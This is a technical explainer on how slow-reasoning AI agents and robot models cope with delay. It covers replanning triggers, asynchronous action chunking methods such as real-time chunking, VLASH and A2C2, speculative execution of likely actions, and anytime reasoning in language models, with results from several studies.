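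Whether a failed attempt matters depends on the task. Walking into a wall in a text game wastes one turn, but a cart driven as if a corridor were empty may hit someone. Huang and colleagues tested only accurate statistics, and the models treated them almost as facts, which would be risky if the statistics were out of date.

Exploring first can improve the next plan even when that plan matches human-written plans less closely. *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (2026) reports that after agents explored a site and replanned, the share of their plan steps that perfectly matched a person's fell from 61 to 56 per cent, yet the agents completed more of their subgoals.

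### Training a model to choose

A language model could also make the choice itself. Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When to Plan*, describe it as a comparison of benefit and cost. The benefit of planning is the improvement the agent can expect from replacing its current plan:

A = E[V(new plan) − V(current plan)]

where V is the reward the agent can expect from here on if it follows that plan, and E is the average over the plans the model might write. The cost has three parts:

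C = C_tokens + C_latency + C_noise

Replanning uses compute, delays the agent's next action, and can hurt performance if the agent changes course too often. The agent should replan when the expected benefit of a new plan, A, is greater than these drawbacks combined, C. Paglieri and colleagues assume that the harm from changing course is proportional to f(1 − Q), where f is how often the agent plans and Q is the average quality of its plans, so frequent replanning does the most harm when the plans are poor.

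The toy model has no equivalent of C_noise. If each new plan makes the agent retrace ground it has just covered, wasting another 20 seconds, each replan takes up 40 seconds instead of 20, and the best interval in the earlier example rises from 155 to about 220 seconds.

The researchers tested planning frequencies in Crafter, a survival game similar to Minecraft. A Llama model with 70 billion parameters, given no further training, played 100 games at each frequency. The researchers then trained a Llama model with 8 billion parameters to choose when to plan. It first imitated 1,024 games in which the larger model had planned at various intervals, then practised by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for doing well. For comparison, they trained another 8-billion-parameter model the same way but without plans.

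| Model | When it planned | Score | Tokens generated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion, untrained | Never | 0.343 | 560 |
| 70 billion, untrained | Every four steps | 0.379 | 11,511 |
| 70 billion, untrained | Every step | 0.349 | 38,836 |
| 8 billion, trained | Never | 0.298 | 878 |
| 8 billion, trained | When it chose to | 0.387 | 1,714 |

The large model did best when it planned every four steps, though the differences were small. In a second test, finding a route through a partly hidden network, the agent that planned at every step doubled back most often. This supports the idea that constant replanning makes an agent change its plans too often. But the best frequency varied with the model. The untrained 8-billion-parameter model got sharply worse in Crafter the more it planned, and Gemini 2.5 Flash did best on the network test with little or no planning.

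The trained model scored slightly higher than the large model at its best planning frequency while generating 85 per cent fewer tokens. The fairer comparison is with the small model trained without plans, which it beat by 0.387 to 0.298. Untrained models that were told to plan only when necessary usually planned either always or never. Reinforcement learning without the imitation stage also failed to teach the model when to plan, and left it worse at the game than one that learned never to plan.

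Even the trained model was imperfect at choosing when to replan. According to another language model that judged its games, it completed 20 per cent of its plans within 15 steps, had good reason to drop another 41 per cent, and did neither with the remaining 39 per cent. When the researchers penalised the model for each planning token, it planned less often and scored about the same, which suggests that by the end of training it could play well without writing out as many plans.

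Crafter pauses while the agent plans, so C_latency was zero. Frequent planning would look much worse in a game that kept running. At 69 tokens a second, generating the tokens in the table would take more than nine minutes when planning at every step, nearly three minutes when planning every four steps, and 25 seconds for the trained model. Training in a game that pauses does not teach a model that a short plan now may be better than a good plan later.

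### Comparing the triggers

Replanning on a timer is a useful safeguard because it needs no sensors and limits how long the agent can follow a plan that no longer works. But when changes are rare, most of the replanning is unnecessary.

Replanning only after a failure needs almost no extra monitoring, because most programs and robot controllers already report when an action has not worked. However, it misses changes that don't cause a visible failure. An agent that buys a ticket after the price has risen above its limit receives a confirmation, so it doesn't replan. Even a visible failure can come too late, since a cart heading towards a parked bed would replan only after hitting it.

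Replanning after noticing a change can prevent such mistakes if the system can tell which changes matter. One option is for a person to specify them. In *Persistent LLM Orchestration of Heterogeneous Robot Teams via Partial Delegation* (2026), a language model directs robots that escort people away from a spreading fire. The program calls the model again when a robot cannot complete its assignment, when all the robots have finished, or when the map changes for a kind of object the user has marked as relevant, such as when new evacuees are discovered.

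An action model can also report its own progress. *Towards Long-horizon Embodied Agents with Tool-Aligned Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) compared replanning based on these reports with having a vision-language model check the robot every five steps. Using progress reports reduced calls to the large model from between 57 and 110 per task to between 0.2 and 2, depending on which action model controlled the robot. However, the robot completed the task in only 34 to 61 per cent of the attempts in which it asked for a new plan.

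*Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination* (Goel, Ellendula and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct comparison of triggers. The agent shares a kitchen with an unfamiliar partner in versions of the game Overcooked, and has to notice when the partner switches tasks, for example from chopping to washing dishes. A small statistical program estimates what the partner is doing and predicts its next moves. If the actual moves are very unlikely under that estimate, the agent interrupts its current job and asks the language model for a new one. To avoid overreacting, the agent does this only if the estimate was stable and confident beforehand and the agent has not replanned very recently.

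The experiment compared this trigger with three others, all using the same planner and information. The averages below cover 20 games for each of nine combinations of kitchen and partner type.

| Trigger | Average score | Replans per game |
|---|---|---|
| Partner contradicts the estimate | 526 | 3 |
| Every ten steps | 529 | 60 |
| Partner finishes a job or holds a relevant item | 502 | 74 |
| A language model decides | 533 | 93 |

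The scores are practically the same, since results varied by hundreds of points between games, but the number of replans is very different. If each replan took 20 seconds, the first trigger would use about one minute of planning per game and the last about 31 minutes. If the kitchen kept running during planning, that difference would probably decide the score.

The timer won clearly in one combination, 515 to 337, so replanning may sometimes help even when the partner hasn't made a surprising move. The statistical program also works only because the researchers listed the possible jobs in advance, and it would be much harder to make such a list for people walking through a hospital.

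Another of their experiments shows why the trigger should be separate from the planner's information. In an open kitchen, the agent averaged 1,190 when the planner's instructions included the estimate of the partner's job but a surprise could not interrupt the agent. It averaged 1,405 when the estimate was used only to interrupt it. Up-to-date information does not help if the agent finishes the wrong job before consulting its planner.

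Letting a language model decide when to replan requires no list, but the model has to run at every check. In Goel and colleagues' comparison, the model that made this decision triggered far more replanning than necessary. Paglieri and colleagues' model replanned more sparingly because they had trained it to decide when to replan, but they trained and tested it on the same game.

Language models can also be wrong about whether a plan still works. In *CLEA* (Lei, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a vision-language model checked every action before two robots carried it out in a real kitchen. Over 12 trials, it rejected 18 actions. Eight were outdated, for example because an object was not in the refrigerator as the planner had assumed, and six were unnecessary. The robots succeeded more often with these checks than without them, but the model doing the checking failed eight times, sometimes stopping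 a valid plan and sometimes missing an error.

Missed changes cause large losses even when they are uncommon. In the example with 20 seconds of planning and a relevant change every ten minutes, the loss rises from 3 per cent to about 22 per cent if the monitor misses one change in five and the agent follows a ruined plan until the monitor detects another change. That is nearly as much as with a timer alone. Adding a timer to the monitor reduces the loss to about 14 per cent. The timer is needed only for the missed changes, which occur every 50 minutes on average, so its best interval is nearly six minutes instead of two and a half.

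That interval could also vary with what the agent is doing. *Multimodal Embodied Agents* (2026), a survey, lists the timing of replanning among the field's open problems. It suggests that a robot moving predictably through free space can go longer between checks than one that is touching objects or about to do something irreversible. The hospital cart could follow its plan down an empty corridor for several minutes, then check again just before it enters the lift.

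## Acting while the next plan is being computed

After a replanning trigger fires, an agent can either stop until the new plan is ready or keep following the old plan while it computes the new one. The second option is called asynchronous execution.

Whether an agent stops to compute its next plan or computes it while acting affects how quickly it can react. Suppose a robot takes L seconds to compute an action chunk and D seconds to execute it. Tang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *VLASH*, consider the worst case, where something changes just after the camera has taken a picture. A robot that stops to compute has to finish the current computation, execute the whole chunk and compute again before its movements reflect the change, which takes D + 2L seconds. A robot that computes continuously while it moves needs only 2L seconds. With a 500-millisecond chunk and a 23-millisecond computation,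 the worst delay falls from 546 milliseconds to 46.

The improvement is that large only because this robot thinks much faster than it moves. The hospital agent thinks for 40 seconds and moves for 50, so asynchronous execution would cut its worst case from 130 seconds to 80, saving the time spent moving but not the time spent thinking.

### A timeline with 50 actions

For example, a robot's model might need 200 milliseconds to compute a chunk of 50 actions, each lasting 20 milliseconds. The inference delay is then 10 control steps. The robot starts computing a new chunk every 25 actions.

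| Time since the camera image | Robot | Model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 ms | Has just finished action 25 of the old chunk | Starts computing a new chunk |
| 0–200 ms | Executes actions 26 to 35 of the old chunk | Computes |
| 200 ms | Switches to action 11 of the new chunk | Delivers 50 actions, the first 10 out of date |
| 200–700 ms | Executes actions 11 to 35 of the new chunk | Starts computing again at 500 ms |

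The first 10 actions are out of date because they cover the 200 milliseconds that have just passed. The robot never uses the last 15 either, because the next chunk replaces them.

This works only if the old chunk lasts until the new one arrives. If H is the number of actions in a chunk, s the control horizon and d the inference delay, the condition is

d ≤ s ≤ H − d

Here s can be anything from 10 to 40. The condition also implies that a chunk must last at least twice as long as the computation, so the hospital agent would need plans at least 80 seconds long.

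Agouzoul distinguishes three faults in this arrangement. First, the arm may jerk when the robot switches chunks, for example if the old chunk steers it over an obstacle and the new one steers it underneath. Averaging the two paths doesn't help, since the average may go straight through the obstacle. Second, the observation is stale, because even the first usable action of the new chunk is based on an image 200 milliseconds old. Third, the robot doesn't correct its actions within a chunk. When it starts action 35, it is still relying on an image 680 milliseconds old, although the camera has supplied newer ones.

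Early remedies focused on smoothing the jump from one plan to the next. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Robot Execution with Masked Action Chunking*, argue that this is not enough, because the actions a robot executes while computing its next plan are still based on an older view of the scene than the new plan is.

### Fixing the committed actions and filling in the rest

Black and colleagues treat the jump like a damaged photograph, where a program keeps the intact part and fills in the rest to match. Their method, real-time chunking, works with models that generate a chunk by starting from random numbers and refining them over several passes. It needs no retraining. In the example above, it would go as follows:

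1. The program estimates the delay. To be on the safe side, it uses the longest of the recent delays.
2. It fixes the 10 actions that the robot will carry out during that delay.
3. On every pass, it pushes the new chunk towards the old one where the two overlap. The push has full weight for the 10 fixed actions, then falls from 0.85 for action 11 to almost nothing for action 25. The model is free to choose the last 25 actions, which lie beyond the end of the old chunk.
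4. When the new chunk is ready, the robot skips the fixed actions and continues with the next one.

The gradual weights keep the model from switching strategy immediately after the fixed actions. The extra calculation raised the model's computing time from 76 to 97 milliseconds.

Black and colleagues tested real-time chunking on a two-armed robot in six tasks, including folding shirts and lighting a candle with a match. When they added 100 or 200 milliseconds of delay, the robot worked as fast as before, whereas a robot that stopped between chunks slowed steadily. Averaging overlapping chunks made the arms swing violently enough to trigger the robot's protective stop. With real-time chunking, the robot also finished tasks sooner than the one that stopped between chunks, even after the researchers subtracted the pauses, which suggests that it made fewer mistakes.

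### Training with simulated delay

Black, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Training-Time Action Conditioning for Efficient Real-Time Chunking*, moved the extra calculation into training. They take a chunk from a recorded demonstration, pick a random delay, and give the model that many opening actions as the demonstrator performed them. The model must produce the remaining actions, and only those count towards its training score. On the robot, the program puts the committed actions at the start of the chunk and the model continues from them, with no extra calculation on each pass.

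A robot trained this way made espresso and built cardboard boxes about as successfully and as quickly as one using the original method, with a total delay of 108 milliseconds instead of 135. In simulation, it did better at delays of two steps or more and very slightly worse at shorter delays. However, engineers have to choose the range of delays before training.

The model can also learn to copy the committed actions and make little use of the camera. *Xiaomi-Robotics-0* (2026), a report from the Chinese company Xiaomi on its robot model, points out that a model can score well this way because successive actions tend to be similar. The robot then moves smoothly but reacts poorly. Xiaomi's engineers let only the actions just after the committed actions draw directly on them, so that later actions have to depend on the images and the instruction.

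### Planning from the robot's predicted position

A robot can calculate where its arm will be when the next chunk starts, because it has already chosen the movements in between. If the gripper is 10 centimetres from the edge of a table and each of the 10 committed actions moves it 5 millimetres farther away, the new chunk should start from 15 centimetres. VLASH calculates this position and gives it to the model with the latest camera image.

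Tang and colleagues found that existing models made little use of the position they received. They therefore trained the models on the same image paired with several later positions, each with the actions that followed it in the demonstration. Because the image stayed the same, the models could choose the right actions only by using the position.

With VLASH, a robot returned 11 of 20 table tennis serves from a person. It returned none when it stopped to compute, when it switched chunks without adjustment, or when it used real-time chunking. In a game of hitting targets as they lit up, VLASH averaged 28.8 hits a round, compared with 11.0 for real-time chunking. The model computed a chunk in about 30 milliseconds on similar hardware, so the image it used was never very old.

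VLASH predicts the robot's position but not its surroundings. *FutureRTC* (Jiang, Zou and colleagues, 2026) also predicts what the cameras will show. It works on the model's internal version of the image, shifting the parts that the robot's movement will shift and filling in what that movement uncovers. It predicts from the latest image, an image from the start of the task and the robot's commands, so it has little basis for predicting where a passing nurse will be.

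### Correcting every action

The remedies so far leave a chunk unchanged once the robot has started it. Sendai, Alvarez and colleagues (2025), in *Leave No Observation Behind*, add a small network that runs at every control step, a method they call A2C2. It receives the newest observation, the action planned for this step, and that action's place in the chunk, which indicates how old the plan is. It then outputs a correction, and the robot executes the sum:

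executed action = planned action + correction

To train the network, the researchers ran the large model on recorded demonstrations and compared its planned actions with the demonstrator's. The network learned to predict the difference, and the large model needed no retraining.

The network is a reactive layer like those in older robots, except that it adjusts a plan instead of choosing its own behaviour. In a simulated manipulation test with a delay of 10 steps and 40 actions executed per chunk, it raised the success rate from 64 to 84 per cent. With no delay and 50 actions per chunk, it still raised the rate from 72 to 82 per cent, because long chunks go out of date while the robot executes them. Correction is better suited to small changes, such as a cup moving two centimetres, than to large ones, such as someone taking the cup away. *VLA-Corrector* (2026) describes a monitor for larger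 deviations, which cuts the chunk short when execution drifts and has the large model compute a new one.

### Comparing the four remedies

The original tests of these methods used different models and software. In May 2026, Agouzoul tested all four in the same two simulators. Kinetix simulates fast physical tasks in two dimensions, such as throwing, catching and balancing. He used small models in 10 of its environments, with 2,048 runs per environment for each setting. LIBERO simulates a robot arm moving household objects. He tested 40 of its tasks, with 10 runs each, using SmolVLA, a compact vision-language-action model that produces actions in chunks of 50.

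A2C2 solved more than 90 per cent of the Kinetix tasks with chunks of 16 actions and a delay of eight steps, while switching chunks without adjustment solved fewer than 40 per cent. Training with simulated delay beat the original real-time chunking at delays above one step and added no computing time. The original method was hardly better than no adjustment when chunks were 30 actions long and delays reached 15 steps.

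The order changed on LIBERO. The table gives approximate success rates.

| Method | No delay | Delay of 20 steps |
|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 61% | 10–12% |
| Real-time chunking | 75% | 20% |
| Training with simulated delays up to 8 steps | 60% | 25% |
| VLASH, trained on delays up to 16 steps | 57–61% | 56% |
| A2C2 | 70% | 58% |

A2C2 was ahead at delays of four steps or more, usually by about 10 points. The success rate of training with simulated delay fell by more than half, although delay had barely affected the method on Kinetix.

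The two methods that fix committed actions may be at a disadvantage on LIBERO because the robot followed each chunk for longer. The control horizon was 50 actions on LIBERO, whereas in the Kinetix delay tests it was equal to the delay, so the model planned again within a few steps. Fixing the committed actions improves the join between chunks but not the dozens of actions after it, all of which A2C2 corrects. This explanation is likelier than Agouzoul's suggestion that committed actions make up a larger part of LIBERO's longer chunks, since eight committed actions are half of a 16-action chunk but less than a sixth of a 50-action one.

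On LIBERO, VLASH also had access to the robot's true future positions, which a real robot would not have. The commands are velocities, while the robot's state is a position, so the program could not predict future positions by simply adding up the commands. Agouzoul instead followed the original VLASH code and took the true positions from the recorded demonstrations. He therefore treats VLASH's LIBERO results as an upper limit. Giving VLASH the true future state on Kinetix made little difference, which suggests the advantage on LIBERO may also be small, but positions may be easier to predict on Kinetix.

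VLASH's performance also depends on the range of delays used in training. On Kinetix, training it on delays of up to 15 steps instead of 4 improved performance at long delays but lowered it by nearly 10 points at short ones. The comparison kept the delay fixed within each run, so it doesn't show how well the methods work when the delay varies, as it does on real robots.

*World Action Models in Real Time* tested two of the four remedies on a real robot with a delay of about eight steps. On its conveyor belt task, training with simulated delay scored 96 out of 100. Real-time chunking scored 30. Its extra calculation lengthened the delay, and it often failed to keep the new chunk close to the actions already committed. Switching without adjustment scored 20 because the arm jerked too much to pick anything up. Stopping also scored 20.

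Stopping to compute worked as well as any remedy on a task that needed precision but involved no moving objects. The robot scored 72.5 for putting a block into a slot when it stopped and 70 after training with simulated delay, though it took 12 seconds instead of 19 with that training. The team also notes that none of its methods handles an obstacle that suddenly appears. In that case, the robot should not execute a new chunk that continues smoothly from the old one.

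### Older predictors in control theory

Engineers dealt with delays in chemical plants long before robots had action chunks. In 1957 Otto Smith, an engineer at Berkeley, proposed what became known as the Smith predictor. It runs a mathematical model of the process alongside the real one and gives the controller this signal in place of the raw measurement:

signal = ŷ(t) + [y(t) − ŷ(t − τ)]

Here τ is the delay, y is the measurement, and ŷ is the model's prediction of what the measurement would be with no delay. The bracketed term compares the measurement with the model's prediction for the moment the measurement describes.

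A shower shows why this helps when its water takes ten seconds to travel from the tap to the head. The water is at 30 degrees and the target is 38, so the controller turns the tap up by eight degrees. For the next ten seconds, the thermometer at the head still reads 30. A controller that used only this reading would keep turning the tap up, and the water would later be scalding. In the Smith predictor, the model calculates that the water leaving the tap is already at 38 degrees. The model also predicts the reading of 30 at the head, so the bracket is zero, the signal is 38 and the controller leaves the tap alone.

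If someone then runs a bath and the water leaving the tap cools by five degrees, the predictor cannot respond for ten seconds, until the cooler water reaches the thermometer and the bracket becomes −5. Prediction lets the controller account for its own actions without delay, but it still detects any other change late. The original design also fails on unstable processes, though later versions can handle some of them.

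Model predictive control is a closer relative of action chunks. The controller uses a model to find the best sequence of actions over a short period, executes the first few, measures again and repeats. If the calculation takes d steps, the controller can compensate for the delay by applying the committed actions to the model first:

x(t), u(t), …, u(t + d − 1) → x̂(t + d)

where x is the measured state, u the committed actions and x̂ the predicted state. It then plans from x̂(t + d) and usually starts its search from the unused part of the old plan.

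Real-time chunking and training with simulated delay retain this scheme's committed actions, and VLASH retains its predicted state, though only for the robot's own body. A2C2 resembles the fast feedback loop that engineers often put beneath a predictive controller to correct deviations from the planned path. Black and colleagues mention model predictive control as a forerunner, but note that it needs an explicit model of the motion and an explicit measure of success, which are hard to write down for folding a shirt. If engineers can bound the disturbances, an explicit model lets them calculate how far a prediction can drift, but the learned methods provide no such calculation.

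### Committing and predicting over minutes

The longest delay in Agouzoul's comparison is 20 steps, or 0.4 seconds at 50 commands a second. At that rate, 40 seconds of reasoning would be a delay of 2,000 steps. There is no evidence that any of the four remedies works at that scale, but some of the ideas behind them don't depend on speed.

Fixing the committed steps is the easiest technique to transfer to language model agents. Before the hospital agent starts to reason, its program could commit the cart to driving down the corridor to the lift and tell the model that the new plan begins there. NASA's Remote Agent similarly scheduled time for making its next schedule. The committed steps should end somewhere the cart can safely wait, because reasoning times vary far more than a robot model's computing times. On Xu's desktop, the slowest decision took four times as long as the fastest. If the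 plan arrives late, the cart waits by the lift, whereas a robot arm in the middle of a movement may have no good default action.

A long commitment is riskier than a short one. If a bed blocks the corridor, the cart can't finish its current move, and it can't use the plan it is computing because that plan starts from a lift it can't reach. The program could then cancel the reasoning at once instead of waiting for it to finish.

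Planning for the expected state could have helped DeepSeek-R1 in Snake, where the snake kept moving left while the model reasoned about its old position. The direction was known, so a program could have predicted the snake's position, say, three squares ahead and asked R1 for a plan from there. The program would have needed to guess how long R1 would reason and check that the three squares were safe.

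For the hospital cart, the program can predict fairly accurately where the cart will be in a minute, but it can only guess whether the lift will be full. It could put both predictions in the model's instructions, mark the second as an assumption, and check that assumption before starting the new plan. If the plan included a second route in case the lift is full, a wrong guess would not require another 40 seconds of reasoning.

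### Preparing likely next actions

Another option is to predict the next step and start work on it early. *Speculative Actions* (Ye, Ahuja and colleagues, 2025) borrows this idea from computer processors, which start likely instructions before finishing the ones that determine whether to run them. A fast model predicts the result that a slow model, a website or a person is about to produce, and the program starts the step that would follow from each prediction. When the real result arrives, the program keeps the work that matches and discards the rest, so the agent takes the same actions it would have taken by waiting, but sooner.

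In a chess experiment, GPT-5 played both sides at a high reasoning setting. While one side was thinking, GPT-5 at a low setting made three guesses at its move, and the other side began working on a reply to each. One of the three guesses was right 54.7 per cent of the time, and games took 19.5 per cent less time on average.

Even perfect guesses would save at most half the time with this method, because it looks only one step ahead. After a correct guess, the next step is already under way, but the program makes no guess about the step after that until it has caught up. If p is the chance that a guess is right and guessing takes no time, the saving over a long task approaches

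p / (1 + p)

For chess, this gives an estimated saving of about 35 per cent. The actual saving was smaller, partly because guessing takes time and partly because some of the correctly guessed positions needed little thought.

Guessing several actions ahead could save more time, but accuracy falls quickly. Chen, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *AOSpec*, examined 1,921 recorded runs of agents working at a command line. A small model's guess exactly matched the next action 20.9 per cent of the time, the next three in a row 2.4 per cent and the next five 1.2 per cent. Their system therefore doesn't predict the full sequence. It guesses only which slow action the agent will request at some point, such as running a long set of tests, and starts it early in an isolated copy of the files. When the agent requests that action, the system uses the result only if the action is identical and the agent's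 own files have not changed since the copy was made.

In replays of recorded runs, this and a method for guessing the output of commands saved 11.8 per cent of the time with a model writing 50 tokens a second, and 32.5 per cent with one writing 1,000. Running tools early saves a smaller share of the time when the model is slower. On the business projects that Artificial Analysis timed, eliminating all waiting for tools would save only about 12 per cent. A slow-thinking agent gains more from the chess method, which starts the reasoning itself early.

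*Speculative Macro Commit for Faster Tool-Using Agents* (2026) reports a time saving of 18.6 per cent over a single model on simulated telephone-company support tasks, with the same task score. If the hospital agent saved a fifth of its 40 seconds, and relevant changes averaged one a minute, the chance that its plan was still valid at the first move would rise from 51 to 59 per cent. That gain is useful, but it would not change how the agent has to be designed. Wrong guesses also cost money, because the discarded work uses tokens.

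Ye and colleagues also tried letting the fast model act without waiting for confirmation. The task was to adjust a setting that controls how an operating system shares processor time between programs. A slow model took 10 to 15 seconds to make each decision. In the meantime, a fast model changed the setting every second, and each decision from the slow model replaced the fast model's latest one. In a 20-second test, the 95th-percentile delay for requests averaged 38 milliseconds with both models, 54 with the slow model alone and 103 with no tuning. Together, the models found the best setting in about 13 seconds, whereas the slow model alone took about 200 and the fast model alone settled on a worse setting. This arrangement suits tasks where the agent can overwrite the setting at any time and a second of poor performance does little harm.

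### Other people, and actions that can't be undone

The predictions that work best in these experiments are about the agent's own actions. VLASH can calculate the position of its arm because nothing else moves the arm. A person walking at normal speed covers 25 centimetres during a robot model's 200 milliseconds of computing, so they are still roughly where the camera saw them. During 40 seconds of reasoning they cover about 50 metres and may be on another floor. People also respond to the agent. A porter who sees the cart heading for the left-hand lane may push the bed to the right to make room, so the agent has to predict where the porter expects the cart to go.

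Li, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Speculate with Memory*, provide some indirect evidence that people's unpredictability makes guessing harder. They gave the guessing model a record of earlier tasks, including its own wrong guesses. In a simulated household that responds the same way every time, this raised the share of correct guesses from 16.3 to 40.0 per cent. In customer service, where the model had to guess the customer's reply before it could guess the agent's next action, the share rose only from 12.7 to 19.9 per cent. The tasks differ in other ways too, so people's unpredictability may not explain the whole gap.

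When other programs can change the state, a result fetched early can be out of date even if the agent guessed the right action. For example, an agent may correctly guess that it will need a ticket price, look it up early, and then use it after the price has changed. AOSpec's check on the starting state guards against this for files, but not for information outside them, such as a live website. Early results from such sources need an expiry time or a second check before the agent relies on them.

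Discarding a wrong guess also works only if the early action had no lasting effect. Li and colleagues start an action early only if it is on a list of actions that read information without changing it. Ye and colleagues would also allow actions that a program can reverse, and they count a refund as a repair for a mistaken purchase. A ticket refund returns the money, but the seat may have been unavailable to another buyer in the meantime, and an apology doesn't change the fact that someone has read an email. Some actions that seem only to read information also have effects. For example, requesting a one-time password early also starts its validity period early.

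An agent can still prepare for an irreversible action without taking it. While the hospital agent reasons about a delivery, it can look up which lifts are working and reserve one, because it can cancel the reservation. If the cart is carrying medicine, the agent can also send it to the ward, but should keep the compartment locked until it finishes reasoning and checks that the patient is still there.

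## Making the reasoning itself respond to time

Asynchronous execution takes the model's thinking time as given and arranges the rest of the system around it. A model could also adjust how long it thinks, stopping early when a bed is about to block the corridor and continuing when nothing is likely to change. *An Analysis of Time-Dependent Planning* (Dean and Boddy, 1988) describes an early version of this problem, in which a robot has to classify each object on a conveyor belt before it reaches the end. A partition hides part of the belt, objects arrive at irregular intervals, and the belt may speed up. The robot is more likely to classify an object correctly if it analyses the image for longer, but a correct answer is useless once the object has gone.

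The robot needs a program that can stop at any moment and still give a usable answer. Dean and Boddy called such programs anytime algorithms. A system can suspend and resume them with almost no overhead, and their answers improve with time in a predictable way. A route planner that quickly finds a rough route through the hospital and then keeps shortening it would qualify, because the cart would have a route to follow whenever it had to leave.

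A performance profile is a curve showing how good an algorithm's answer is after each amount of computing time. Some programs have a one-shot profile, meaning they give no useful answer until they finish and don't improve it afterwards. Others improve quickly at first and then more slowly. If the robot's programs have this second kind of profile and several objects are on the belt, the robot can repeatedly give the next slice of computing time to the object whose curve is rising fastest. Dean and Boddy thought one-shot programs were good enough when the time available hardly varies, because engineers can design the program to finish in that time. *Using Anytime Algorithms in Intelligent Systems* (Zilberstein, 1996) surveys the harder problem of controlling a system made of several anytime algorithms, such as a cart whose vision program and route planner share one computer.

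### When more thinking is worth the delay

A performance profile shows what an agent gains by thinking longer but not what it loses by acting later. In 1991 Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald combined the two in a rule for choosing between thinking and acting. Schut and Wooldridge (2002), in *The Control of Reasoning in Resource-Bounded Agents*, give a version of it that can be written as

net value of thinking = expected improvement in the action − cost of the delay

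The agent keeps choosing the computation with the highest net value, and acts when no computation has a positive net value. Thinking can improve the action only if it might change which action the agent takes. If the cart will pass on the left whatever the model concludes, further reasoning about the lane has no benefit, and any delay it causes is a loss.

Suppose the cart's default route is right half the time, and each ten seconds of reasoning halves the gap between the route's chance of being right and a ceiling of 90 per cent. Suppose also that a relevant change during the reasoning makes the route wrong. The last two columns of the table give the chance that the route is still right when the cart sets off.

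| Thinking time | If nothing changes | One change a minute | One change every ten minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 10 s | 70% | 59% | 69% |
| 20 s | 80% | 57% | 77% |
| 30 s | 85% | 52% | 81% |
| 40 s | 87.5% | 45% | 82% |

The agent should reason for about 40 seconds in the quiet corridor but only about ten in the busy one. Another ten seconds in the busy corridor would improve the plan, but the harm from the delay would slightly outweigh the benefit. An agent that always reasons for 40 seconds would do worse in the busy corridor than one that took the default route without thinking.

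Looking only one step ahead can make an agent stop reasoning too early. DeepSeek-R1 spent its first paragraphs in Freeway restating the rules. If the cart's model did the same for ten seconds and reached 80 per cent only after 20, ten seconds of reasoning would lower the chance of success in the busy corridor from 50 to 42 per cent, but 20 seconds would raise it to 57 per cent. A one-step check would reject the first ten seconds and never reach the gain. *Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2012) proved that whenever the one-step check calls for more computation, the best possible policy does too, but the check may stop when the best policy would continue.

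The rule is hard to apply to a language model because nobody knows the profile for the problem it is working on. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (2026) proposes measuring the profile by assigning reasoning budgets at random and comparing success rates on the same problem. The paper also suggests why a model might continue after reasoning has stopped helping. If its training favoured features of long answers regardless of correctness, more text can still have value by the standard the model learned without improving the answer.

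### Is a reasoning model an anytime algorithm?

Researchers can measure a rough performance profile by cutting a model's reasoning short. *Budget-Aware Anytime Reasoning with LLM-Synthesized Preference Data* (2026) cuts the reasoning off after a chosen number of tokens and has the model answer from what it has so far. Repeating this at several lengths shows how quickly answers to maths, science and trip-planning problems improve.

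In *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?*, Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2025) let open-weight models finish maths and programming problems, then reran the problems, interrupting the reasoning at points between 10 and 90 per cent of its original length. With a few exceptions, later interruptions gave better answers, and the researchers describe the models as behaving "almost like anytime models".

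However, when interrupted early on a hard problem, some models continued reasoning inside the answer, which became up to ten times longer than usual. Wu and colleagues call this reasoning leakage. Forcing the model to begin its answer in the required format made answers to maths problems shorter but less accurate. It had little effect in programming because the models continued reasoning in code comments. A cart's program could therefore end the reasoning on time and still wait a long time for an order.

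Leakage may partly explain why untrained truncation failed so badly in the Real-Time Reasoning Gym, where R1 usually produced no move. Wu and colleagues gave credit for a correct answer however long it was, but in a game that keeps running, a long answer can arrive too late to count.

Asking the model to hurry caused a different fault, which Wu and colleagues call panic. On hard problems, some models ended their reasoning almost at once and gave a wrong answer. Accuracy fell by up to 30 per cent on these problems, though it held up on easy ones. A request made near the end of the reasoning sometimes lengthened it, because the model wrote about the request instead of finishing. Having a model reason in very short notes from the start did not prevent panic, and on difficult maths it raised one model's panic rate from 3.8 to 13.1 per cent.

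A slow agent also has to handle new information, which Dean and Boddy's definition doesn't cover. Wu and colleagues changed the problem while the model was reasoning, for example by correcting the range of scores a jury could award. When the change came late, performance fell by up to 60 per cent. In many failures, the model's reasoning expressed doubt that the correction was genuine, then continued with the original problem. Wu and colleagues then added a sentence, written as if by the model, saying that it had verified the update. This removed the loss on easier maths and reduced it on harder problems. On a robot, the same sentence would also make the model more likely to accept a faulty sensor reading.

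The smallest model, with 1.7 billion parameters, handled updates poorly even on simple problems, while the 8- and 32-billion-parameter versions did much better. *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026) found a similar pattern when users changed their instructions during long web tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 did best when the change came late, apparently because it could keep much of its earlier work, whereas Claude Haiku and DeepSeek-V3.1 did best when it came early. Speech seems to be harder. *EchoChain* (2026) tested voice models on 200 conversations in which someone interrupted them mid-reply with something that changed the answer, and no model passed more than half of the conversations.

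A reasoning model is thus close to an anytime algorithm on a problem that doesn't change, if someone also limits the length of its answer. Wu and colleagues could not run the full test on closed models because the companies that sell them don't let outsiders interrupt the reasoning.

### Training for a time limit

The faults above come from models that had practised only uninterrupted reasoning. *Optimizing Anytime Reasoning via Budget Relative Policy Optimization* (2025) describes a training method called AnytimeReasoner that interrupts the model during practice. For each problem, it draws a token budget b at random, cuts the reasoning there and has the model answer from what remains. The aim is to maximise

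J = E[r(q, t₍b₎)]

where q is the problem, t₍b₎ is the first b tokens of reasoning, r is the reward for a correct answer, and E is the average over problems and budgets. Reasoning that reaches a usable answer early therefore earns more than reasoning that reaches the same answer only at the end. The method did better than standard reinforcement learning both when the model was interrupted and when it could finish. *Avoiding Overthinking and Underthinking* (2026) criticises it for drawing budgets from the same distribution throughout training, regardless of how far the model has progressed.

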